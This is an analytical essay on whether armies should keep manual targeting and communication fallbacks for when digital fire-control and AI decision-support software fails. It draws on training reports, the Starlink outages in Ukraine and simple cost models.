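A headquarters can keep its target list on cards or a printed sheet, with each target's number, location, description, priority and the time somebody last saw it. The time of the last sighting matters most because the staff can't refresh the list automatically. If a clerk prints the list every six hours, the latest copy will be three hours old on average when the software fails, which is too old for most moving targets. A printout made before an intrusion also gives the staff an independent record to compare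 with what's on the screen.

An *overlay* is a transparent sheet that goes over a paper map and shows friendly positions, boundaries and places the guns must not hit. Allies can share overlays without sharing software or even a language. According to Blackman, a 2016 article in the Army's artillery journal recommended them for multinational operations for this reason, but acknowledged that speed and accuracy required digital systems that could exchange data. Overlays are also hard to keep consistent. If 12 units hold copies and a clinic opens in a village, someone in each unit has to draw it in, and a unit that misses the message could fire on the clinic.

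To calculate anything, the battery needs to know where it is and which way its guns point. A crew can find its position from a map or by measuring from a surveyed point. For direction, Blackman recommends the *aiming circle*, a surveyor's instrument with a magnetic needle, which an enemy can't jam, although nearby vehicles and power lines can disturb it. At night the crew can also use Polaris, which lies close to true north, and correct for the difference using the position of a second star, Kochab. The correction matters because, at a range of 10 kilometres, an error of half a degree in direction puts a shell almost 90 metres to one side.

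At sea, navigators can use the stars to find their position as well as their direction. They measure the angle between a star and the horizon, then work out the ship's position with printed tables and a clock. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle shifts the result by one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), and a clock error of four seconds can do the same. The US Navy teaches this method again. It is accurate enough for crossing an ocean, but not for launching a weapon that needs its launch position to within metres.

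### Manual methods that fail with the software

The artillery lists five requirements for accurate fire: the location of the target, the location of the guns, information about the weapon and ammunition, weather data, and a correct calculation. People can meet all five without AFATDS, but they often need something else that the same attack would remove.

| Task | Manual method | What it may still depend on |
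|---|---|---|
| Locate the target | Map, compass and sight | A clear view, a map on paper instead of a tablet, a way to report |
| Locate the guns | Map, or measurement from a surveyed point | Survey data, which may come from GPS-aided equipment |
| Point the guns | Aiming circle or stars | No metal near the needle, or a clear night sky |
| Allow for weather | Test shots at a known point | Spare shells and an observer who can report the result |
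| Calculate | Charts and printed tables | Equipment that the unit may not own |
| Pass orders | Voice, wire or messenger | Radio, or wire that somebody has already laid |

Radio is the most common dependency. Blackman summarises another officer's 2017 thesis, which found that all five requirements depended on FM radio. An observer could locate a target by hand, but doctrine at the time didn't explain how to report it without a working radio. The thesis also noted that the Army recommended communicating by wire and plotting by hand, but the official equipment lists for artillery units left out the wire and didn't guarantee the plotting boards. Some units may have acquired this equipment since then, which a commander can check in an afternoon by asking to see it.

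### Layered communication plans

A *PACE plan* lists four ways to pass the same message: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A battery might use its data network first, then voice radio, then a field telephone and finally a messenger. Each method is usually slower than the one before it or carries less information. A spoken fire order with a read-back might take 40 seconds. A messenger on a motorcycle, covering 10 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour, takes 15 minutes. That is acceptable for delivering tomorrow's target list but too slow for a moving truck.

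A backup means of communication helps only if it fails for different reasons from the others. A tablet, a satellite telephone and a chat application may all depend on the same satellite network, so one failure could disable all three. Wire and messengers avoid jamming, but shellfire can cut wire and messengers can get lost.

The plan also has to set when to change layers. If headquarters gives up on the data network after two minutes of silence and the battery waits ten, they will be on different layers for eight minutes and unable to hear each other. Both need the same rule, and the battery needs a code to check that a voice order came from its own side.

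Lost communications can cause mistakes as well as delays. In one case from the 2017 thesis, a disruption led a unit to process the same fire mission twice, and the unit had to stop firing until an investigation ended. A written log with mission numbers is a slow but cheap protection against such duplication.

### What forces teach now

*Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the US Army's artillery school at Fort Sill, which also trains Marines, began reducing its manual gunnery teaching about a decade earlier and restored it because of the growing threat of cyberattacks. According to the Army's posting of the article, field exercises there now include a failure of AFATDS, after which students carry on with charts, pencils, plotting pins and protractors. Staff Sergeant Chad Payne, an instructor, also argued for teaching the charts because soldiers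 who don't understand them don't understand what the computer is doing. If he is right, manual practice should also help operators notice false output, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The 2019 training circular tells battalions to practise their tasks with everything working, with degraded digital systems and fully by hand. Taken literally, that means running each task three times instead of once, and commanders are already short of time. A commentary in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, attributes the lack of manual training in many units to time constraints.

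Soldiers may lose the manual skills they learned at school once they join their units. Blackman spent two years as a trainer at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where brigades carry out realistic exercises. He saw many artillery units struggle when a digital system failed and hesitate to use manual techniques unless a trainer was watching. He admits to a bias in favour of manual methods, and he had served only on a howitzer without digital systems, so he may have judged other units harshly. But trainers who weren't arguing for manual methods have also found weaknesses. Holiday, Sahi and colleagues (2025), in *NTC's FDC Ways To Success*, write that the problems they saw in fire direction centres at the National Training Center in California had persisted for a year. Limpert, in an Army artillery article, says many units struggle to get the most out of AFATDS itself. Units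 still learning to use AFATDS will find it hard to set aside days to practise with charts.

Some units do set the time aside. *Last line of defense*, an older U.S. Army article, describes an exercise in Washington State. Private First Class Bronson Koeber, who operated his battery's chart, called the work "kind of stone age stuff" and himself "the fallback guy". That is a fair description, but one person is not enough, because he needs a colleague to check his plot and another to take over when he sleeps.

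Navigation on land has a similar history. In 2016 General Robert Neller, then commandant of the Marine Corps, wanted Marines to practise without email or GPS, and worried about getting those under 25 to care about maps, according to Marine Corps Times' *commandant to marines get out your map and your compass* (2016). *Most Army Squads Falling Short on Infantry Skills, Reports Find* (2019) described young sergeants in most of the Army's infantry and close-combat units who could not do basic land navigation. The Army has since put navigation without GPS back into its first course for sergeants, where instructors found that some students had never learned to plot a point and others had forgotten how, according to the U.S. Army's *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course*. In December 2026 a leader of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment made a similar appeal, reported in *US Army must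 hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026). Ten years of such appeals suggest that the skill fades whenever units stop practising it.

A NATO exercise in Germany gave a more encouraging result. Polish special operations troops crossed nearly 100 kilometres of forest and farmland while American paratroopers, drones and tracking dogs hunted them, according to TechRadar's *Polish Elite troops went 'low-tech' to evade drones*. They navigated by map and terrain and left much of their equipment unused because its signals could give them away. So a force may choose manual methods even when its equipment works. But the troops did use a drone at the end, to attack a simulated jamming site. They were also elite troops on a single mission, so a conscript battery could not expect to do as well.

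In Ukraine, manual and digital methods have overlapped. Sherstuk's application for the D-30 howitzer replaced a slower method, so the crews who adopted it already knew how to work without it. NV's *The gods of war are still here* (2026) reports that Ukrainian gunners have since moved from Soviet-era guns to modern Western systems and that drones have changed their tactics. Probably fewer of the newer gunners have had to calculate by hand under fire. In China, writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the PLA keeps some data on paper, but this doesn't show that anyone there can direct artillery using paper records.

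Instructions for working without Maven may also be forthcoming. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM 40B FIRES* (2026), a self-described unofficial Army training manual for using Maven in artillery and air defence, has a chapter on degraded operations. It is a draft on a non-government website, so it is weak evidence of what the Army will adopt.

### Whiteboard maps at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division spent ten days at Fort Irwin with NGC2, the Army's new command platform. Soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. Axios reported that some of them also kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. Other soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. No one has reported that the whiteboards were a response to those problems or to fear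 of an attack.

A whiteboard map is a limited fallback that shows where units were when somebody last drew them. That is enough to keep a company from firing on a neighbouring unit, but the map doesn't locate targets or calculate how to hit them. Axios doesn't report how many soldiers used one or how well the boards worked. DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, the military's own report on the event, describes how the network speeds up decisions but doesn't mention any trial of the division without it.

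The reason the soldiers gave also means the whiteboards may not last. Lieutenant General Edmond Brown, who runs the Army's training command, promised in November that units would no longer receive new technology just before a major exercise, according to MeriTalk's *T2COM Chief*. With more practice, soldiers will trust their tablets and may put the boards away. Unless commanders ordered soldiers to keep using the boards, the habit would then disappear just as the division came to depend fully on the platform.

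When the same division became the Army's first digital division around the turn of the century, at least one of its commanders banned paper maps from a command post to make soldiers use the digital ones, according to Small Wars Journal's *When the Screens Go Dark*. Such a ban is an effective way to teach new software. Army researchers who followed the change reported in 2002 that many leaders liked the digital systems, but warned that soldiers had to master the basics of fighting before they could make good use of them.

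### Speed and accuracy

Blackman calls digital artillery "unarguably" faster and more accurate, and his preference for manual methods makes that admission more convincing. It is harder to say how much faster it is. The best-known comparison is the reported drop in calculation time from minutes to under 15 seconds with Sherstuk's application. Calculation is only a small part of a mission, which also includes finding the target, passing the order and waiting for the shell to land. A unit could get a better figure by timing its own crews on the same targets with and without the computer.

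Staff now take 12 to 18 hours to assign aircraft, crews and weapons to a day's air strike targets, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that AI would reduce this to a few hours. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation, but they checked it against the Air Force's manual and think it still holds. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day starts. Moving one aircraft to a new target after that forces changes throughout the plan, and people can work through these in time only in the simplest cases. An air headquarters without its software could therefore still run a campaign against fixed targets, but it would struggle to react to anything new.

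Manual targeting reduces speed more than accuracy if an observer can see where the shells land and correct the aim. Without an observer, errors in the map, the weather data and the calculation go uncorrected. A force with enough shells can make up for some of the lost accuracy by firing more of them, as Ukrainian gunners did when they gave up on Excalibur.

### Staff as the limit

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to take people and time out of decisions as one risk of AI-enabled decision support. Software speeds up collecting and combining information much more than it speeds up judgement. Leaders who see the whole process get faster may conclude that the judgement needs fewer people too. If they cut staff, those who remain have less control over the software, and the force is less able to cope when the software fails.

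They give this as a warning and don't measure the effect, but arithmetic shows how it could arise. Suppose each target takes 30 minutes of staff work with the software and 150 minutes without it. Twenty people can process 40 targets an hour with the software and eight by hand. To process 40 an hour by hand, the headquarters would need 100 trained people, and it could not find the other 80 during a battle. It could still choose the eight most important targets, but choosing also takes experienced people, and in a small staff they are the same people who would be plotting.

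When a team is small, the first thing it loses is probably the second check, in which another soldier plots the target independently. A centre with four soldiers can have two plotting while one works the radio and one keeps the log. With two soldiers, one plots and the other talks to the guns, so there is no second plot to catch an error. The team still produces orders, so from outside the fallback would appear to be working.

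The same brief lists staff savings as one of the software's main benefits, because the people it frees can move to other jobs. Whether this weakens the fallback depends on where they go. If a former targeting officer now plans logistics in the same headquarters and practises the old job twice a year, the commander can call that officer back within the hour. If the Army abolishes the post, the commander has nobody to call. A corps that has learned to do with 20 people what once took 2,000 faces this choice for many posts.

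The fallback also depends on people outside the headquarters, because a staff working by telephone needs someone at the other end who knows how many rockets the battery has left. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the details a planner needs in one shared database, and they complain, with reason, that these are scattered among spreadsheets, notebooks and the memories of individuals in dozens of units. But if units stop keeping their own records because the database holds everything, the person answering the telephone won't have the information either when the database is down.

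## Whether armed forces need a non-automated fallback

The argument for keeping a non-automated fallback has five premises:

1. Capable enemies will attack targeting software.
2. Some of those attacks will succeed.
3. A force without a fallback will then stop targeting or act on false information.
4. Manual methods still achieve enough to matter.
5. Keeping them costs less than it saves.

The evidence is best for the first two premises and thinnest for the fifth.

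### Whether attacks will come and succeed

Chinese doctrine puts the links that serve headquarters among its first targets, and Iran has already struck radars and data centres. The threat of jamming and physical attack is therefore hard to doubt, but the threat of intrusion is less certain. An intruder who can read a target list may prefer to keep spying, because disabling the system would end that access. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, also cites research that finds such access hard to create and maintain. But an enemy can jam a link or bomb a server without gaining access first, so the first premise holds even if no intruder ever disables a system.

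Allies and suppliers can also cause an outage. On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. Several operations failed. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Sources cited in Western media blamed the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Ukraine's president.

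The second premise is weak for sensors and stronger for the servers behind a platform like Maven. Digital networks are in some ways tougher than the ones they replaced. Schneider, writing about nuclear forces, notes that early warning once depended on a few scarce satellites but now draws on many kinds of sensor. An attacker would need a separate way into each kind, and software can discard a reading that contradicts the rest. However, the sensors send their data to a small number of processing centres. Schneider considers false data inserted there the most dangerous kind of attack, because operators may stop trusting any of the system's output.

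Older tests of American weapons also support the premise. Testers got into some systems by guessing the administrator's password or finding the default one online, and crashed another with a simple scan, according to Lawfare's *Summary* of GAO's 2018 audit. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing by then, but the premise requires only that some attacks succeed. The rest of the argument depends more on how long their effects last, and recent disruptions have varied widely in length. The Starlink outage of July 2025 lasted about two and a half hours, while Amazon's damaged data centres in the Gulf were still partly out of action after six months.

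### What happens to a force without a fallback

In an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, Nordquist gives the strongest version of the third premise, that a single day without cyber capabilities could be catastrophic if it stopped the United States from projecting power. One objection is that soldiers improvise, as Ukrainian drone crews did when they kept flying missions without video during the July 2025 outage.

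Russia's loss of Starlink in February 2026 is a better test. Russian units had been using terminals obtained through third countries. By 31 January Ukraine had blocked signals to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, and on 2 February it announced that only registered terminals would keep working. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, according to The Insider's *No connection*. NDTV's *With Starlink Offline For Russia, Ukraine Launches Major Counterattack*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a later Ukrainian figure of roughly 400 square kilometres.

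Russian commanders lost the live video they had used to direct attacks and turned to radio, which Ukraine could intercept. Soldiers who kept rebooting their dead terminals gave away their positions, and Ukrainian forces struck them. Russia then tried short-range wireless networks and other satellite services, and The Insider expected it to lay cables and field telephone lines as well.

The case is limited as evidence because Russia lost a communications link, not targeting software, and most of the accounts come from Ukrainians. UNN's *Starlink shutdown paralyzed key tactic of Russian troops* reports that Ukraine's military also partly credited bad weather. Most of the recovered land was open fields and small villages, and Russia, with three times as many troops, kept the overall advantage.

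The Russians kept fighting, so the third premise is too strong. The argument needs only the more defensible claim that a force without a practised fallback performs badly while it improvises, and that a prepared enemy can exploit the delay. The case also shows that radios are not enough if the enemy can listen to them.

A fallback also lowers the probability of tampering at which staff should switch off suspect software. Suppose sound software is worth 100 units a day and compromised software does 100 units of harm. Without a fallback, the threshold is 50 per cent. If manual work yields 10 units a day, the threshold falls only to 45 per cent, but if it yields 50 units, the threshold falls to 25 per cent and staff can act on much weaker evidence of tampering.

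### Whether manual methods are too slow

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an Americans for Responsible Innovation paper that is wary of autonomous targeting, includes in the serious case for AI its ability to process information at speeds "no human team can match". For missile defence, this objection defeats the fourth premise. A missile detected 400 kilometres away and travelling at two kilometres a second arrives in 200 seconds. The manual fire mission described earlier took five minutes to produce its first order, and no amount of practice would make it fast enough. The backup for missile defence has to be another machine, such as a battery's own radar when data from headquarters stops.

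An older analog weapon can retain much of the effectiveness of its digital replacement. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Schneider (2016) compares two versions of the Soviet-designed SA-3 air defence missile system. The analog version has an advertised 50 per cent chance of destroying a target with one missile, and the digital upgrade has a 72 to 99 per cent chance. If each shot is independent, two missiles from the analog system have a 75 per cent chance, slightly above the lowest figure for one missile from the upgrade. However, the older radar tracks fewer targets and its crew needs more training. Sellers also tend to overstate performance, so the advertised figures may be too high.

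Outside missile defence, manual methods still work mainly against stationary targets. How much this limitation matters depends on the campaign. A force trying to stop supplies from crossing a river could do much of the job manually, while a force hunting mobile missile launchers could do very little of it that way.

Another objection, that the enemy may be degraded too, strengthens the case for a fallback. Heavy jamming can disrupt both sides, so a force has less need to match its normal speed. If both sides lose their software and one can still do 10 units of work by hand while the other can do two, the first has a five-to-one advantage. But an enemy may find an attack that spares its own systems, as Ukraine did by registering its terminals. A force doing 10 units of work by hand would then face an enemy doing 100, and the fallback could only limit the damage until repairs were finished.

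### What a fallback is worth

A simple model gives a limit on what a force should pay. Suppose targeting software yields 100 units of value when it works, but is down 20 per cent of the time. The force gets 80 units on average. Training for manual work reduces normal output by a share *c*, which costs 80 × *c*. Manual work yields *m* units during outages instead of nothing, which adds 0.2 × *m* on average. The fallback pays when

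0.2 × m > 80 × c, or equivalently c < 0.0025 × m

The first column of limits in the table comes from this formula. The second gives the limits if the same outages occur at moments that account for half of the campaign's value.

| Yield of manual work during an outage | Highest cost worth paying, random outages | Highest cost worth paying, outages at moments the enemy chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.25% | 1% |
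| 10 units | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50 units | 12.5% | 50% |

The first row assumes that 20 people using Maven can do the work of 2,000, which is the best-known claim for the software. The same 20 working by hand would then produce a hundredth of the output, and almost no training for manual work would be worthwhile. But the comparison behind that ratio is loose. If the true effect is a tenth of the one claimed, the second row applies. The third row applies if a few priority targets account for half the value and the manual team can reach them.

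A fallback is more valuable when the enemy can choose when the software fails. In the model, if the software fails at random for a fifth of the time, the force loses a fifth of the software's value. An enemy who attacks it during the opening assault or a river crossing might destroy half the value in the same number of hours. Manual work can then save more, and the limit on *c* is four times as high. The enemy can't always wait for the best moment, since an intruder may lose access first. An enemy who knows about the fallback may also attack when manual work is least useful, for instance while its own forces are moving fast, which would lower *m*.

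The assumption that software is down 20 per cent of the time is demanding, because it means nearly five hours a day. One outage of two and a half hours in a month is about 0.35 per cent. At that rate, it would be worth giving up at most 0.035 per cent of normal output to keep even a 10-unit fallback. Ordinary faults are therefore a poor reason to keep a manual fallback, unless they coincide with a crisis. The case for one depends on a war with an enemy who can keep the software down for long periods or at critical times.

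Training time is scarce, and Schneider concedes that manual practice takes time away from digital skills and that keeping hard-copy processes is expensive. Staff are also under pressure to learn the new tools quickly. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls bringing AI into the Army's targeting work a "paramount" necessity. But giving up a share of training time usually reduces output by a smaller share, because the last days of practice with a tool add less than the first. If a staff gave up 5 per cent of its software training and became 1 per cent slower, *c* would be 1 per cent. No one has published a measurement of this for a targeting staff, so the fifth premise remains the least certain.

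### The capability-vulnerability paradox

The model covers only what happens after a war has begun. Schneider (2016) argues that dependence on software could also help to start one. In what Schneider calls the *capability-vulnerability paradox*, digital systems make a force more effective but also give both sides more reason to strike first.

Schneider sorts states into three groups. *Digitally independent* states use almost no digital technology in war, so they are hard to hack but also weak. *Digitally enabled* states fight better with their networks but can still fight without them. Their radar, for example, can take targeting data from elsewhere but can also find targets by itself. *Digitally dependent* states can no longer fight without their networks. The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* defines them as states that keep no analog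 or hard-copy processes for when digital ones fail. Under this definition, an enabled force becomes dependent when it gives up its last fallback. In 2016 Schneider thought that few if any states were fully dependent, but that the United States was moving that way.

Suppose a strong state's forces have a combat strength of 100 with their networks and 30 without them, and a weaker opponent's forces have a strength of 50. The opponent would lose if the networks were working but could win if it disabled them first, which gives it a reason to attack early in a crisis. The strong state knows this, so it has a reason to destroy the opponent's means of attack before the opponent uses them, and a war could start even if neither side wanted one.

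If a fallback keeps the strong state at 60 units without its networks, the opponent can't win by disabling them, and both reasons to strike first become weaker. If the fallback keeps it at only 40, the opponent still wins after a successful attack. Preventing a first strike therefore requires a much better fallback than the cost model requires to justify the training. Ten extra units could easily be worth the cost of training without discouraging an attack.

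Schneider draws a parallel with oil. Engines made navies far more capable but also dependent on fuel supplies, and an American embargo that threatened to immobilise Japan's fleet contributed to the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. This is a single case, and Japan had other reasons for war. However, Schneider reports in a 2026 essay that studies of past incidents, war games and surveys have found that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. These findings are only partly relevant, because most of the incidents were far smaller than an attempt to paralyse an enemy's whole command system, which might also involve missiles.

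The 2026 essay tries to reconcile the two positions by considering how a network is laid out. Suppose 12 sensors report to one processing centre. Destroying three sensors removes a quarter of the picture, but destroying the centre removes all of it. An attacker can be confident about the effect of hitting a single centre, which makes a deliberate first strike tempting. If the same sensors report to several centres over separate routes, the attacker can't be sure what one strike would achieve. Schneider, in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, similarly attributes the danger to dependence combined with weaknesses an enemy can exploit. A force could therefore reduce the incentive to attack it by spreading its processing across several centres, without training people to work manually.

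### Joint command as a partial answer

In discussing Chinese doctrine, Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Blinding The Elephant* raises a similar concern about Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's project for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The article says JADC2 blunts attacks on time sequence because its software can quickly suggest a substitute for a destroyed weapon. But JADC2 runs on the kind of networks and cloud services that the PLA intends to attack, so the article calls it only a "partial solution".

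The article recommends keeping JADC2 and adding older skills. The Pentagon would check how well units in the Indo-Pacific can use radio, and train them to navigate without satellites and operate with little guidance. Graduates of courses that teach this, such as the Army's Ranger School, would get priority for posts in the region. *Decentralised operations* of this kind reduce the need for communication, because a battery commander who already knows which bridge matters and when to stop firing needs fewer messages from headquarters.

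The article overstates how safe the older methods are when it describes high-frequency radio as free of "the risk of intrusion". A simple voice radio may not carry malware, but an enemy can still jam it, listen to it or locate the sender. The article also gives no estimate of cost, and one of its examples, a hijacked F-35, comes from a novel. Its claim that JADC2 is not enough on its own is better supported than its claim that radio and map-reading would make up for what JADC2 lacks.

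### The case for hardening and redundancy

Instead of maintaining a fallback, a force could spend the money and time on making its software harder to disable. In the cost model, reducing downtime from 20 to 18 per cent adds two units of value, the same as a fallback that yields 10 units during outages. At any initial level of downtime, a fallback that preserves a tenth of normal output adds as much value as removing a tenth of the downtime. Hardening also protects work that people can't do by hand, including missile defence, and can stop some attacks that staff would never have noticed, while a fallback helps only after somebody decides to use it.

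Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco lean towards this approach. They argue that careful engineering, training and oversight can limit the risks of AI, and they insist on comparing those risks with the faults of existing methods. In 2018, GAO urged the Pentagon to sustain its efforts to secure weapon systems, and said that a shortage of skilled staff and difficulty sharing information about vulnerabilities were obstacles. Neither GAO nor Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed manual targeting as the main remedy.

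For nuclear networks, Schneider rates duplicate sensors and command centres as the safest option and the most expensive. Hardening the existing centres is cheaper but less safe because it depends on the defenders keeping attackers out, which the essay notes is difficult to prove. A force can count its spare servers but not the undiscovered flaws in its systems. Spare servers can also share a flaw. If four sites run the same program, a missile strike on one would leave the others working, but a single malicious update could disable all four. The update couldn't affect a paper chart, although the data on the chart may still be wrong.

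Past neglect gives some reason to doubt that armed forces will harden their systems as promised. In 1991 the US National Research Council warned that attacks and disruptions would increase as computer networks grew. The Pentagon more or less ignored that warning and at least five later ones, according to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018), an account of GAO's findings. Armies have also neglected map-reading and manual gunnery, so the same doubt applies to maintaining a manual fallback, but neglected manual skills are easier to detect. One morning's exercise shows whether a crew can plot a fire mission, while a software test that finds no flaw may have missed one.

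Whether to spend on better security or a fallback depends on the cost of removing the next tenth of the downtime. This may be low at first, since changing default passwords and checking outside code cost little compared with the damage a breach could do. It usually rises once the easy faults are fixed. A force with very weak security should probably spend on that first, while one that has already fixed the obvious problems would gain more from a fallback.

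### Civilian harm and the duty of precaution

Staff working by hand have less information, which could put civilians at greater risk. They may lack recent images of a village or hold an old copy of the no-strike list. The law of armed conflict still requires them to check that a target is military as far as is feasible without the software, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

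The commander also remains responsible. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, leaves it to commanders to give final approval and decide how much risk is acceptable, as Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* notes. A commander who loses the software can postpone a strike, ask for another observer or choose a target away from houses. The choice is harder if waiting would leave friendly troops under fire, but the commander must still make whatever checks are possible.

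It is uncertain whether manual work would harm more civilians overall. Suppose a staff using software strikes 40 targets an hour and makes mistakes on 2 per cent of them, or 0.8 an hour. By hand it strikes eight an hour and makes mistakes on 4 per cent, so the hourly number falls to about 0.3 because it attacks fewer targets. But if it eventually strikes all 40 targets by hand, it will make 1.6 mistakes, twice as many as with software. Unguided shells may also endanger more people even when the target is correctly chosen. If the software is compromised, continuing to use it could be worse than either manual work or uncompromised software.

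This objection is a stronger argument for limiting manual targeting than for having no fallback. A force could decide in peacetime that manual teams may strike only targets an observer can see, or that they must use a no-strike list printed within the past day. Such rules would reduce the fallback's output, so it would justify fewer resources. A staff with no practised method or agreed rules might still carry out manual strikes in an emergency, probably with less care.

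### Three policies compared

*Full manual capability* means keeping enough trained people, charts and communications to do a large part of normal targeting by hand. A *small trained core* is a team in each headquarters and artillery battalion that practises regularly and handles only the most important targets. The third policy, *graceful degradation alone*, relies on local copies of the software and several kinds of communications link, with no manual training.

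To compare them, suppose again that the main system is down 20 per cent of the time. For 15 of those 20 percentage points, a local copy can still produce half of normal output. For the other five, no computer works or is trusted. Working by hand, the small core yields 20 units and the full manual staff yields 50. The last column assumes that half of the campaign's value falls during outages, with 20 units falling when local copies still work and 30 when no computer is usable or trusted.

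| Policy | Assumed cost in normal output | Value, random outages | Value, outages at moments the enemy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0% | 80 | 50 |
| Graceful degradation alone | 2% | 85.9 | 59 |
| Small trained core alone | 1% | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| Graceful degradation and a small core | 3% | 86.1 | 64.5 |
| Full manual capability | 25% | 70 | 62.5 |

The yields and costs are guesses, and different guesses would change the ranking. Adding a core to graceful degradation gains a negligible 0.2 units when outages are random, but 5.5 when the enemy chooses their timing. Nearly all the benefit comes from cases where the local copies also fail, for example because one false update has reached them all, so a force that could rule out such failures wouldn't need the core.

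Full manual capability comes second in the last column, even though maintaining it greatly reduces normal output. It would overtake the combination there if that reduction were less than about 21 per cent, but with random outages the reduction would have to be less than about 5 per cent. Reductions that small seem unlikely for a large headquarters. In the earlier example, a staff of 20 would need 50 people to reach even half of its normal pace by hand. Equipment raises the same problem. According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, it is difficult to imagine the American services maintaining parallel fleets of digital and analog weapons. Full capability makes more sense for an army that still has manual crews and older guns, because it would not have to rebuild the skill.

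The small core would take the least staff time to try. Three shifts of four people, each practising 15 days a year, would use 180 working days, or about 0.4 per cent of the total in a headquarters of 200 people who each work 230 days. Artillery units would need their own trained crews, and if a third of the team moved to other posts each year, the headquarters would have to train four replacements. A core that small couldn't process dozens of targets an hour, and in Schneider's terms it would probably preserve too little strength to remove an enemy's reason to strike first. But it could keep the guns firing at a bridge or a depot while technicians worked out which copies of the software were safe to restart.
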